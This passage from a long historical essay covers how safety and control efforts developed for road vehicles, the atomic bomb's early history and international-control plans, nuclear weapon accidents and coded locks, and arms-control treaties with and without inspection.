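| 1988–97 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
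| 2008–17 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 per 13.7 million |

By the last period, the risk was 39 times lower than in the first. Barnett credits better technology, training and the work of safety agencies, but the study did not measure how much each contributed. The improvement has been uneven. In 2018–22, the death risk was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the best, even though accident reports are available to everyone.

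Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. Many of these people died from faults that nobody understood at the time. Far more people have died on the roads, but a smaller share of those deaths came from causes that nobody understood.

### What car makers already knew

No government could send a team of investigators to every car crash, so researchers studied crashes in large numbers. By the mid-1950s they knew that many drivers died when the steering column struck their chest, and that many other occupants died when a door flew open and they fell out. Ford's 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub, and buyers could pay extra for a padded dashboard and lap belts. Ford advertised the package heavily, but Chevrolet sold more cars that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety does not sell.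 Chevrolet's lead was weak evidence for this, because it had also outsold Ford the year before.

In 1959 the Swedish car maker Volvo introduced a seat belt that crossed both the lap and the chest and fastened at a single point beside the hip. Its inventor, Nils Bohlin, had designed aircraft ejection seats. Volvo patented the belt but let other manufacturers use the design for free. Even so, most American drivers went without it for another quarter of a century.

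Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that manufacturers knew how to build safer cars and chose not to. The first chapter criticised how General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair handled on the road. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader's life, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. A federal study later found that the Corvair handled about as well as comparable cars. Nader's claims about what happened to people inside a car once it crashed were better founded.

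The hearings came as annual road deaths rose from about 36,000 in 1961 to nearly 51,000 in 1966. That September, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. The first standards took effect in January 1968 and covered equipment such as seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces the standards.

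### The airbag dispute

Federal regulators first proposed in 1969 that cars should protect occupants even if they did not fasten a seat belt, which in practice meant airbags or automatic belts. Manufacturers objected to the cost and questioned whether airbags were reliable. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped. Successive administrations issued, postponed or rewrote the requirement, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not properly justified the cancellation.

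The next rule, in 1984, phased in automatic protection but would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population required seat belt use. Car makers then lobbied for belt laws. Many states passed them, though not enough to cancel the rule. Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, nearly thirty years after the first proposal.

Some of the worries about airbags were justified. Early ones inflated with enough force to kill some children and small adults in minor crashes, and manufacturers had to redesign them. Frontal airbags also saved fewer lives than seat belts in the United States in 2012, about 2,900 compared with about 15,500, according to the NHTSA study *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015).

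### Deaths per mile

The U.S. traffic death rate fell from 25.54 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1920 to 14.97 in 1929, 5.50 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, with 36,640 deaths.

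Americans drove about 3,294 billion miles in 2024. At the 1966 rate of 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles, about 181,000 people would have died. The actual number was 39,254, or about 142,000 fewer.

The 1966 act does not account for all of that decline. The death rate fell by 78 per cent between 1920 and 1966, and by another 78 per cent between 1966 and 2024, and the first fall took twelve years less. As with steamboats, safety improved for a long time before there was any effective federal law. But the death rate had stopped falling by the early 1960s and was higher in 1966 than in 1961.

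Kahane uses measurements of how well each device works to isolate the vehicles' contribution to safety. Of 1,000 unbelted drivers who would have died in frontal collisions with other vehicles in 1960-style cars, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have saved 42 per cent of the remaining 879, leaving 510 deaths, and airbags would have cut those to 381. Using such measurements to work backwards from actual deaths, Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

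The total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, so it is not an estimate of what regulation achieved. But fewer than 2,000 of those lives were saved in the eight years before the federal standards took effect, which suggests that voluntary action accomplished little on its own. Kahane also finds that safer vehicles explain only about half of the improvement. Between 1960 and 2012, they cut the risk to people in cars and light trucks by 56 per cent, while safer roads, less drunk driving, better medical care and changes in who drove and where together cut it by 57 per cent. Combined, these reductions match the 81 per cent fall in the death rate per mile (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19 of the original risk remained).

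### The cost of waiting

FHWA's yearly figures add up to about 1.6 million deaths on American roads from 1900 through 1967. Not all of these deaths were preventable, and cars brought enormous benefits in the same years, but the deaths continued long after engineers had found good remedies. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988. The number more than doubled mainly because new state laws led millions of people to wear seat belts that had been in their cars for years.

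Those estimates also give a rough idea of how many people died because of the delay. In 1988 vehicle technology prevented about 25 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks. If it had prevented the same share from 1975 to 1984, about 50,000 more people would have survived. That figure somewhat overstates the effect of the belt laws, because cars on the road in 1988 were also newer and better equipped, but most of the difference came from people not wearing the belts they already had.

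## The atomic bomb: attempts at control before and after its first use, 1939 to 1949

Some of the scientists involved in developing the atomic bomb foresaw an arms race years before anyone had a weapon, and they tried to prevent it. Between 1939 and 1946, scientists and officials tried secrecy, private appeals to heads of government, and a plan to put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under international ownership. None of this stopped the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in August 1949.

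### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release energy and two new neutrons, each generation of reactions would be twice as large as the last. Eighty doublings give about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. No one yet knew of an element that behaved this way. Szilard patented the idea anyway and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

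In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and recollections, quotes Szilard's fear that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". This is close to the dilemma Collingridge described in his book 45 years later. British physicists were unimpressed because they thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind, and suspected him of wanting to profit from his patent.

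In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

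A chain reaction would be possible only if each fission released enough neutrons, and a team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris was well placed to find out whether it did. Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February 1939 that he might later cable a request for secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Paris without mentioning secrecy, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in print that fission releases neutrons.

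Germany had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's results, and Szilard's friends cabled a detailed scheme to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and a rival American group agreed to take part.

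The French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They feared losing credit, and then funding, to anyone who broke it, and they expected copies of the manuscripts to leak. On 22 April they published their estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and the number was high enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a nuclear project.

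Secrecy worked better from 1940, once Europe was at war and American journals cooperated. Fermi withheld his finding that graphite was suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Another physicist, Louis Turner, withheld a paper on making the element now called plutonium, a bomb material much easier to purify than uranium. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

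Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks that keeping the graphite result secret probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. But Ord also reports that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and that the Germans apparently did not notice. The Germans worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb for themselves that July. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. That more modest estimate seems right, since the Germans made so little use of what others did publish.

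Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany and to have the United States investigate it. In August 1939 he arranged for Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was ready, because the large American programme grew out of a British report in 1941.

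Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign more important than the letter. The campaign got physicists used to checking papers for security before publication. That job passed from the scientists to the journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the Army. The people who set up these arrangements expected them to be temporary.

### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would make the surrounding air hotter than anything previously known on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might then fuse and release enough heat to set off fusion in the neighbouring air, until the whole atmosphere burned. This could happen only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it, mainly as radiation.

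Teller's first estimate did not rule out a runaway reaction. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the group, told his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. The group immediately redid the calculation and found that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had seemed possible only because Teller had made very cautious assumptions. The first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, did not ignite the air.

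This was an early example of a safety assessment before deployment, for a hazard that nobody could study by trial and error. Ord praises the scientists for taking it seriously but points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He also compares their assessment with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, for which scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, predicted a yield of 5 megatons. The actual yield was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

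The comparison shows that very capable physicists could overlook an important reaction. But the 1942 group had an easier question, because they only had to show that the losses would exceed the gains by a comfortable margin, not predict the size of an explosion.

### Appeals before the bomb was used

The physicist Niels Bohr had joined the Allied project after escaping from occupied Denmark. He believed the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb whatever the Americans did, and that the best time to discuss control was while the Soviets were still allies. He thought Stalin would find it harder to trust a later offer of cooperation if he first learned of the weapon when it was used. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to argue for telling the Soviets about the project. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he called for open exchange of information and some guarantee of common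 security, but he did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants.

Churchill rejected the idea and thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Accounts of Roosevelt's reaction differ. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a GovAI study, find that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but had mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk. The documents better support Zaidi and Dafoe's account. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note that rejected disclosure and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

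That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, made the same argument through official channels. They warned the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspection. But few officials knew the bomb project existed, and little serious planning followed until after Hiroshima.

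On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory quickly wrote a dissent. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack would cost the United States the trust it needed for an international agreement. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in an uninhabited place. The basic science was already widely known, so secrecy could not protect the United States for long. They warned that other countries might have bombs within ten years (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017).

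James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered ways to demonstrate the bomb and reluctantly concluded that none would work. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year, and a second bomb struck Nagasaki three days later. The government released the Franck Report in early 1946 with some passages censored.

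A public demonstration might have preserved some goodwill, but it would also have revealed that the bomb worked. Ord considers this one of the most important secrets, because governments had hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might fail. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima, and a successful demonstration in a desert would have given it much the same reason to expand. Franck and colleagues understood that a demonstration could help only if an agreement followed.

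### A plan for international ownership

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the next month. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee relied on a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and wrote much of their report.

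*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March 1946, rejected the simplest arrangement as too weak. Under it, countries would have run their own nuclear plants, promised not to make bombs and admitted inspectors. Because the same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes, inspectors would have to work out what an owner intended, or notice a few kilograms of material missing from a large factory. Countries would also compete to build plants that they could later convert to military use. And inspectors who did no research themselves would struggle to keep up with the people they were inspecting.

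The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead directly to a bomb. Inspection would be much easier because only the Authority could lawfully mine or enrich uranium, so any national mine or enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

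Individual countries could still run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, nuclear material mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The report admitted that a skilled country could remove the added isotope, and other scientists soon criticised the plan for relying on denaturing. It did not separate peaceful from military uses as cleanly as the plan needed.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he made important changes to it. On 14 June 1946 he presented the Baruch Plan, which Williams (2005) calls revolutionary, and told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

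| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | International authority owns mines and plants | Authority runs the most dangerous plants; private firms can mine and refine | Countries keep their own plants |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage, with no date | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Other countries decide how to respond | Swift punishment, with no Security Council veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws; veto remains |

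Baruch strongly emphasized removing the veto, but critics such as Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought the issue hardly mattered. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the Security Council's rules. By telling the American public that removing the veto was essential, Baruch made it difficult to compromise on a point with little practical value.

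The order of the steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to show both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. The Soviet plan was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have had to disarm almost immediately with little assurance that nobody else was building a bomb.

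The United States exploded two more bombs that July, in tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 30 December the UN commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. The commission continued until 1952, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts, but never came close to an agreement.

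### National control and the Soviet test

While the UN talks continued, Congress created a system of control within the United States. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly over bomb materials and the plants that made them. The Act resembled the Acheson–Lilienthal plan in this respect, but Congress could impose it without a rival's consent.

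The act also made nuclear information secret by default and restricted sharing it even with Britain, America's wartime partner. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

American officials had expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium and doubted that the Soviets could use poorer ore. The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Uranium captured in Germany had brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Ord reports that spying is often estimated to have saved them one to two years, so even without spies they would probably have had a bomb by about 1951.

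### Why international control failed

Stalin's attitude was probably enough to prevent an agreement. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is one participant's recollection, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but the Soviet government's actions are consistent with what Gromyko said.

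Stalin also had good reason to distrust the American offer. Any staged plan would have left the United States with a working arsenal while the Soviet Union gave up information, and Baruch made this imbalance worse. Inspectors thorough enough to convince Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to destroy, and better drafting could not have removed that risk.

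American domestic politics mattered less than Stalin's opposition. It helps explain why Truman chose Baruch and why Baruch could not retreat on the veto. The fight over the Atomic Energy Act also took up much of the time that scientists might have spent improving the international plan. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 turned the public further against sharing anything. A more skilful negotiator could have offered better terms, but probably not terms that Stalin would have accepted.

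The main studies disagree most about secrecy. Ord treats Szilard's campaign for secrecy as one of the scientists' notable successes, though he finds that secrecy later failed against Soviet spies, who supplied about 10,000 pages of material. MIRI counts it as a partial success. Zaidi and Dafoe put much more weight on the damage secrecy did to American decisions. Groves used his control of information to win arguments, and security rules silenced Bush, Conant and Szilard when they doubted his forecasts. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would have 196 bombs, but at the end of the year the United States had about seven.

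These studies differ partly because they examine different years and rivals. Withholding a few results from Germany in 1940 did little harm and may have helped. By 1946 secrecy was harder to defend. The Soviets had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but Truman did not learn until 1947 how few bombs the United States had, and he was visibly shocked.

### Whether earlier action could have changed the outcome

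A successful secrecy pact in 1939 would probably have delayed the atomic bomb by months, perhaps a year. After the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week, and all five major powers in the war eventually started nuclear programmes. Even that delay could have mattered, because the first American bomb was ready only weeks before Japan surrendered. If every programme had been delayed by a year, the war might have ended before anyone could use a bomb.

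Bohr's plan is harder to judge. Ord argues that, in hindsight, it had little downside because spies were already giving the Soviets American secrets. That is only partly true for the summer of 1944. The Soviets had known since 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb, but they received the most detailed information about its design in 1945. But the United States could have told Stalin about the project without revealing the design, which would have given away almost nothing he didn't already know.

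It is much less clear that telling him would have achieved anything. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946. They think control would have required much larger changes, such as fewer conflicts between the two countries in Europe and Asia, or equal military strength. They also note that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so this single failure does not prove that control was impossible.

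The evidence about Stalin still makes their conclusion more convincing than the hope that an earlier approach would have prevented the arms race. Earlier candour might have produced a smaller agreement, such as a limit on testing. The scientists had predicted the arms race correctly, and Bush and Conant's four-year estimate was very close. The danger was clear before the first bomb existed, at the stage when Collingridge's dilemma suggests a technology is easiest to control, but neither government would give up the weapon or trust the other to do so.

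## Weapons already in service: accidents, locks and treaties, 1950 to today

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons and kept many of them ready to fire at short notice. Engineers tried to make an accidental or unauthorised explosion less likely, and diplomats tried to limit how many weapons each side had. No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, though American safety experts did not take this as proof that the weapons were safe. The last remaining treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

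### Three bomber crashes

Early American bombs were safe because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the conventional explosive that would set it off, and put the two together only when they meant to use the bomb. In the late 1950s the armed forces adopted "sealed-pit" weapons, which held both at all times, because they wanted some bombers ready to attack at any moment.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the new design's risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because four separate controls had to work before a weapon would go off. A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". According to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lewis Strauss warned in 1958 that a crash might set off the conventional explosive and scatter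 plutonium, which is radioactive and toxic, and that people might then have to leave the area.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The break-up started an arming sequence in both bombs that normally needed human action. One bomb completed almost the whole sequence and came down intact by parachute. It did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute did not open. The impact turned its switch to "armed", but also broke the electrical contacts.

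Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at the government's Sandia National Laboratories, later concluded that one simple, vulnerable switch had prevented a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports that the bomb was 260 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The switch worked as designed, but switches of the same type had failed in other incidents, and the crash had moved the one in the second bomb. The Joint Chiefs had counted several separate safeguards, but a single accident defeated most of them at once.

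The next two accidents confirmed Strauss's warning. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft above the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on the ground and spread plutonium over farmland. The US Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. In January 1968 a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs went off. Both crashes led to large clean-ups on an ally's territory.

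The Air Force reduced its routine flights with nuclear weapons on board after Palomares and ended them after Thule. Ending the flights removed the hazard more surely than any new switch could have. Strauss had described the danger eight years before Palomares, so officials could have known everything the accidents revealed. The accidents changed how officials weighed contamination against readiness.

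### How safe was safe enough

A nuclear explosion requires the weapon's conventional explosive to go off in a carefully controlled way, but a fire, a bullet or a fall is more likely to set it off at one point first. Under the "one-point safety" standard, designers have to show that the chance of a significant nuclear explosion in such an accident is no more than one in a million. The standard does not prevent the conventional explosion or the spread of plutonium, so designers later turned to explosives that are harder to set off by accident. The standard also does not address the danger at Goldsboro, where the bomb came close to firing in the normal way.

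A 1959 Sandia study concluded that perfect safety was impossible as long as the armed forces wanted weapons ready for use, and that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". It also argued that the military had its own reasons to care about accidents, since an explosion might turn the public against nuclear weapons or lead commanders to think that a war had begun.

In the late 1960s the US government set a target that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, across an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, should be no greater than one in a million a year. Experience alone could never show that the arsenal met this target. If the true risk had been one in twenty a year, or 50,000 times higher, the United States would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of going twenty years without an accidental explosion (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

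Yet officials relied on that kind of record. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts reported that they could not predict when some weapons would explode in a severe accident, or even calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials replied that because no accidental explosion had occurred, more studies and gradual improvements to the arsenal were acceptable.

The experts kept pressing, and in 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. In a history that the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published, William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, recalls "mostly delaying actions" in response. Sandia's staff took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings, and some defence officials were furious. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's main recommendations in principle in 1979. A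 dispute over a missile that bombers carried on alert lasted until 1990, when the Secretary of Defense banned loading it in peacetime. By then Senator John Glenn had taken an interest, the laboratory directors had testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* had reported the problem.

The sequence of dates supports Stevens's account, though he is a partisan witness who spent much of his career on one side of these arguments. The people who best understood the risk needed help from Congress and the press to get the weapons changed. Nuclear weapons had no equivalent of aviation's independent investigator or its regulator with the power to ground a fleet, and secrecy kept most outsiders from knowing there was anything to investigate.

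### Coded locks

A coded lock, which the Americans named a permissive action link, guards against a different danger, the use of a weapon without permission. The weapon will not work until its crew enters a code, which a higher command must first release to them.

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Western Europe, including some on allied aircraft and missiles. One worry was "an Ally Seizing a Weapon", according to the National Security Archive's collection on the period. President Kennedy halted further shipments until there were plans to fit locks. In June 1962 he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, for both American and allied forces. He chose the broadest of five options that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

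Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a single disturbed person, satisfy the legal requirement that the United States keep control of its weapons, restrain troops tempted to fire without orders in a crisis, and, hardest of all, make a weapon useless to a group that had stolen it. He thought the available locks would stop a disturbed person and deter troops from firing without orders, but that full protection against theft needed more research. He believed the existing equipment, though imperfect, could support a crash programme, but he considered that a policy choice and left it to Kennedy. He recommended developing better locks whatever Kennedy decided.

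The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. A crew waiting for a code might never receive it if an attack destroyed the headquarters or cut communications. Some officers also worried that rushed installation would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the locks were simple, and that in an emergency commanders could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the existing level of readiness. That was a fair answer, but it made the protection depend on where commanders chose to keep the code.

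Pride was also a factor. When Sandia's engineers proposed another safety device and nicknamed it a "goofproofer", Air Force officers told them that the Air Force had no personnel who goofed off.

A National Security Council memorandum of March 1963 gave the NATO locks the highest national priority. But in August, officials postponed a decision on locks for the long-range Minuteman missiles in the United States until they had seen a feasibility study, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

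Accounts conflict over what happened after Minuteman missiles were fitted with locks. Blair (2015), a nuclear command researcher who was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, maintains that until 1977 the unlock code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* quotes an earlier account in which Blair recalls a checklist that required crews to make sure the panel showed only zeros. He thinks Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, worried more about a lock delaying a wartime order than about an unauthorised launch.

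Blair's account is first-hand and specific, and it fits the military's earlier objections, but one officer's memory is not enough to establish what happened across the whole force. If it is right, the locks resembled the seat belts that most American drivers left unfastened. The military had installed the locks that engineers supplied, but the people in charge saw them as an obstacle to their work.

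### Making a rival's weapons safer

Each superpower also had reason to want the other's weapons under firm control. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch, for example, would have killed Americans. But explaining a safety device could reveal how a weapon worked, or help a rival keep more weapons on alert.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this problem in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using American dealings with the Soviet Union and later Russia, with China and with Pakistan. He finds that the complexity of a safety technology strongly affects whether a country can share it. Explaining the general idea can be enough for a simple technology, but a complex one depends on practical knowledge that specialists have to teach in person over a long period. They will do this only if they trust one another not to use the contact for spying.

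The first coded locks were simple enough that Americans could share the idea without handing over a design. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks' purpose in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it, and American scientists raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at a conference. Once Soviet engineers understood why the locks were useful, they could develop them for their own weapons.

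China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and the United States refused. By then American engineers had built the locks into the weapons, as Wiesner had recommended in 1962, so it was harder to explain the locks without also explaining the weapons. Meetings between American and Chinese weapons scientists had begun only recently, and they stopped in 1999 after accusations of Chinese spying. American and Russian laboratories cooperated more in the same decade. Their scientists had met during arms treaty negotiations, and they went on to work together on guarding nuclear material and on warhead safety.

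Pakistan accepted training and security equipment from the United States after September 2001, but the Americans withheld their lock designs. Pakistani officials also feared that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable Pakistan's weapons. A recipient's distrust can therefore block a transfer even when the other side is willing.

With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s needed money and was friendly to Washington, while relations with China were getting worse, and these facts by themselves might explain much of the difference. But Ding's account explains, as politics alone cannot, why the United States could tell the Soviet Union, its main enemy, about locks a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis and then refuse a less hostile China thirty years later.

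It also gives a reason to keep specialists in contact when relations are poor. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson from the Soviet case. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but official cooperation has since broken down. In July 2026 NTI (2026), an American non-profit, helped host unofficial talks between experts there.

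### Treaties with and without inspectors

Safety devices can make each weapon less dangerous, but only governments can agree to have fewer weapons. Four examples show how much such agreements depend on whether the parties can check on one another.

| Agreement | What it restricted | Means of checking | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | Secret Soviet programme until the early 1990s |
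| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and missile plants | 2,692 missiles destroyed by 1991; American withdrawal in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | International inspectorate | Declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023; violations by Syria |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each for Russia and the United States | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | No inspections after 2020; expiry in 2026 |

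The Biological Weapons Convention was possible because the governments involved thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, after a review found that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that other countries could copy them cheaply. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed. The negotiators left out inspections, which would have been intrusive and difficult because a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons.

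The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, stress that defectors, rather than the convention, exposed the programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

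Inspections might not have caught the Soviet program either. British and American experts toured several Soviet sites in 1991 and found strong signs of weapons work, which their hosts flatly denied. But the experts knew where to go because a defector had told them. The United States later rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, partly because it feared they would expose companies' secrets.

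Checking compliance with the INF Treaty was much easier. Missiles are large, and because the treaty banned a whole class of them, a single one would prove a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had used the same reasoning about uranium mines in 1946. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched soldiers destroy them and made visits at short notice. For 13 years each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

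Stalin had refused foreign inspectors, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. He wanted to cut military spending and remove the missiles that the United States had begun deploying in West Germany in 1983, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes. Each side now had weapons the other wanted removed. The United States had demanded the right to inspect any place at any time, but after Soviet negotiators agreed, it accepted more limited inspections because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own secret facilities.

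Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Continued inspections at the agreed sites might not have revealed a missile that Russia built elsewhere, but they would have given both governments more information than accusations alone.

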